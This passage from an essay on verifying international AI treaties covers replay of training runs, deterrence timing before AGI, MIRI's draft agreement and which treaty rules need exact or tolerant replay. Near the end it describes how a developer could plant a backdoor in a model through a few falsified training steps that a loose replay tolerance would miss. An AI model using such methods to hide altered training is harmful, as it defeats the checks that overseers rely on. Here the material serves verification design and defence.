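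Verification also becomes a weaker deterrent as AGI approaches, because less time remains to punish a cheat. Suppose that a state gains 10 units by cheating and, if caught, loses 2 units of trade per month until AGI arrives. With 24 months left, even a 50% chance of detection makes the expected loss 24 units, which is more than the gain. With four months left, the state would lose only 8 units even if detection were certain, so no improvement in replay could deter it. In the model, states may also hold back somewhat out of fear, since a cheat risks sharing in a catastrophe. For cases where that fear isn't enough, RAND recommends penalties and rewards that would still apply after AGI arrives.

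This is a strong argument for fast checks. In the earlier example of a 64-chip facility, an inspector needs 11 days to replay one segment, which may be too slow in the last months. Inspectors can see a power reading or a cut cable immediately.

The arms-control argument concerns how much certainty governments demand. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. That year's treaty left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections.

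Replay would raise the same question. If 1% of a run's segments are false, raising the chance of detecting at least one from 95% to 99% means replaying 160 more random segments. No experiment can show whether that gain is worth exposing those segments' confidential records to the replay facility. The essay adds that better monitoring can make agreement harder, because even narrow reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. Negotiators should therefore start discussing how much doubt is acceptable while engineers are still designing the equipment. The level they accept would determine how many segments to sample, what tolerance to set and how much leakage to allow.

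### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), could begin without replay. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and move AI chips from all but the smallest clusters into declared, monitored sites. Verification could use inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and features on the chips. It could also include re-running declared work, but the treaty doesn't depend on this.

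If the available methods can't give enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is much easier to check than a training run. Idle chips are very expensive for their owner, so each state has a reason to help develop replay or another method that would let its chips run again. The approach suits an agreement whose members consider the danger extreme. A government that wants only advance warning of large training runs is unlikely to accept idle data centers.

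### How much precision each rule needs

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers having different rules in mind. The table shows what kind of replay some of these rules would need.

| Rule | Replay needed |
|---|---|
| No large training runs | None |
| Declare every run above a set amount of computing | None to search for undeclared runs; tolerant replay to confirm the size of declared ones |
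| Limit the share of computing used for AI research | Tolerant replay of sampled jobs |
| Run only approved models | Tolerant replay of sampled answers, or cryptographic proof |
| No forbidden uses of approved models | Exact replay, plus a review of the prompts and answers |
| Train only with approved data and methods | Exact replay, or a tolerance tight enough to stop small planted changes |

A ban on large runs needs a register of chips first, then inspectors and limits on the connections between chips, and then power and traffic sensors. Researchers could postpone work on replay until the states want to permit some large runs. A requirement to declare large runs would also start with the register, because the main risk is an undeclared run.

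**A limit on research computing** should start with company logs and domestic auditors, as the AI Futures Project proposes. Auditors would need to repeat a sample of jobs, which they could do with ordinary software on the same type of chip the company used, since a 1% error in the result hardly affects an estimate of chip-hours. Taps would become important when a rival government has to trust the logs.

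For a rule about approved models, developers should first publish hashes of the approved weights. A verifier could then use a test like DiFR, or proofs like FlashProve's if they become practical. Tolerance is a smaller problem than it may seem. In a discussion of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, one participant worried that a 1% tolerance would let an undeclared model write 1% of a server's answers. Another replied that the tolerance applies to the tokens within each answer, so an answer written entirely by a different model would stand out.

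Forbidden uses are harder to find because they run on the approved model. The verifier has to know that it has seen all the prompts, and an inexact replay can miss a secret prompt in a batch. Work on this rule would start with taps and exact inference, then move to tools that review prompts and answers without revealing them.

Exact training replay matters most for **rules on training data and methods**. A developer could plant a backdoor with a few false training steps, and *OVIG* showed how much an attacker can achieve under a loose tolerance. Its tighter limit on gradients stopped the attacks it tested, so tolerant replay may eventually be enough here too. Even then, exact replay lets developers store fewer checkpoints and lets the verifier compare results from different makes of chip, and the zero-knowledge agenda requires it.

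Work should begin with the records that replay will need, even though replay itself may be years away, because a developer can't go back and hash the steps of a finished run. If a developer trains a model in 2027 with kernels that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and keeps no hashes, a facility completed in 2030 won't be able to replay that run exactly. To make exact replay possible, the developer would need to use deterministic kernels, hash the state at each segment boundary, and keep the data, the software and some full checkpoints.
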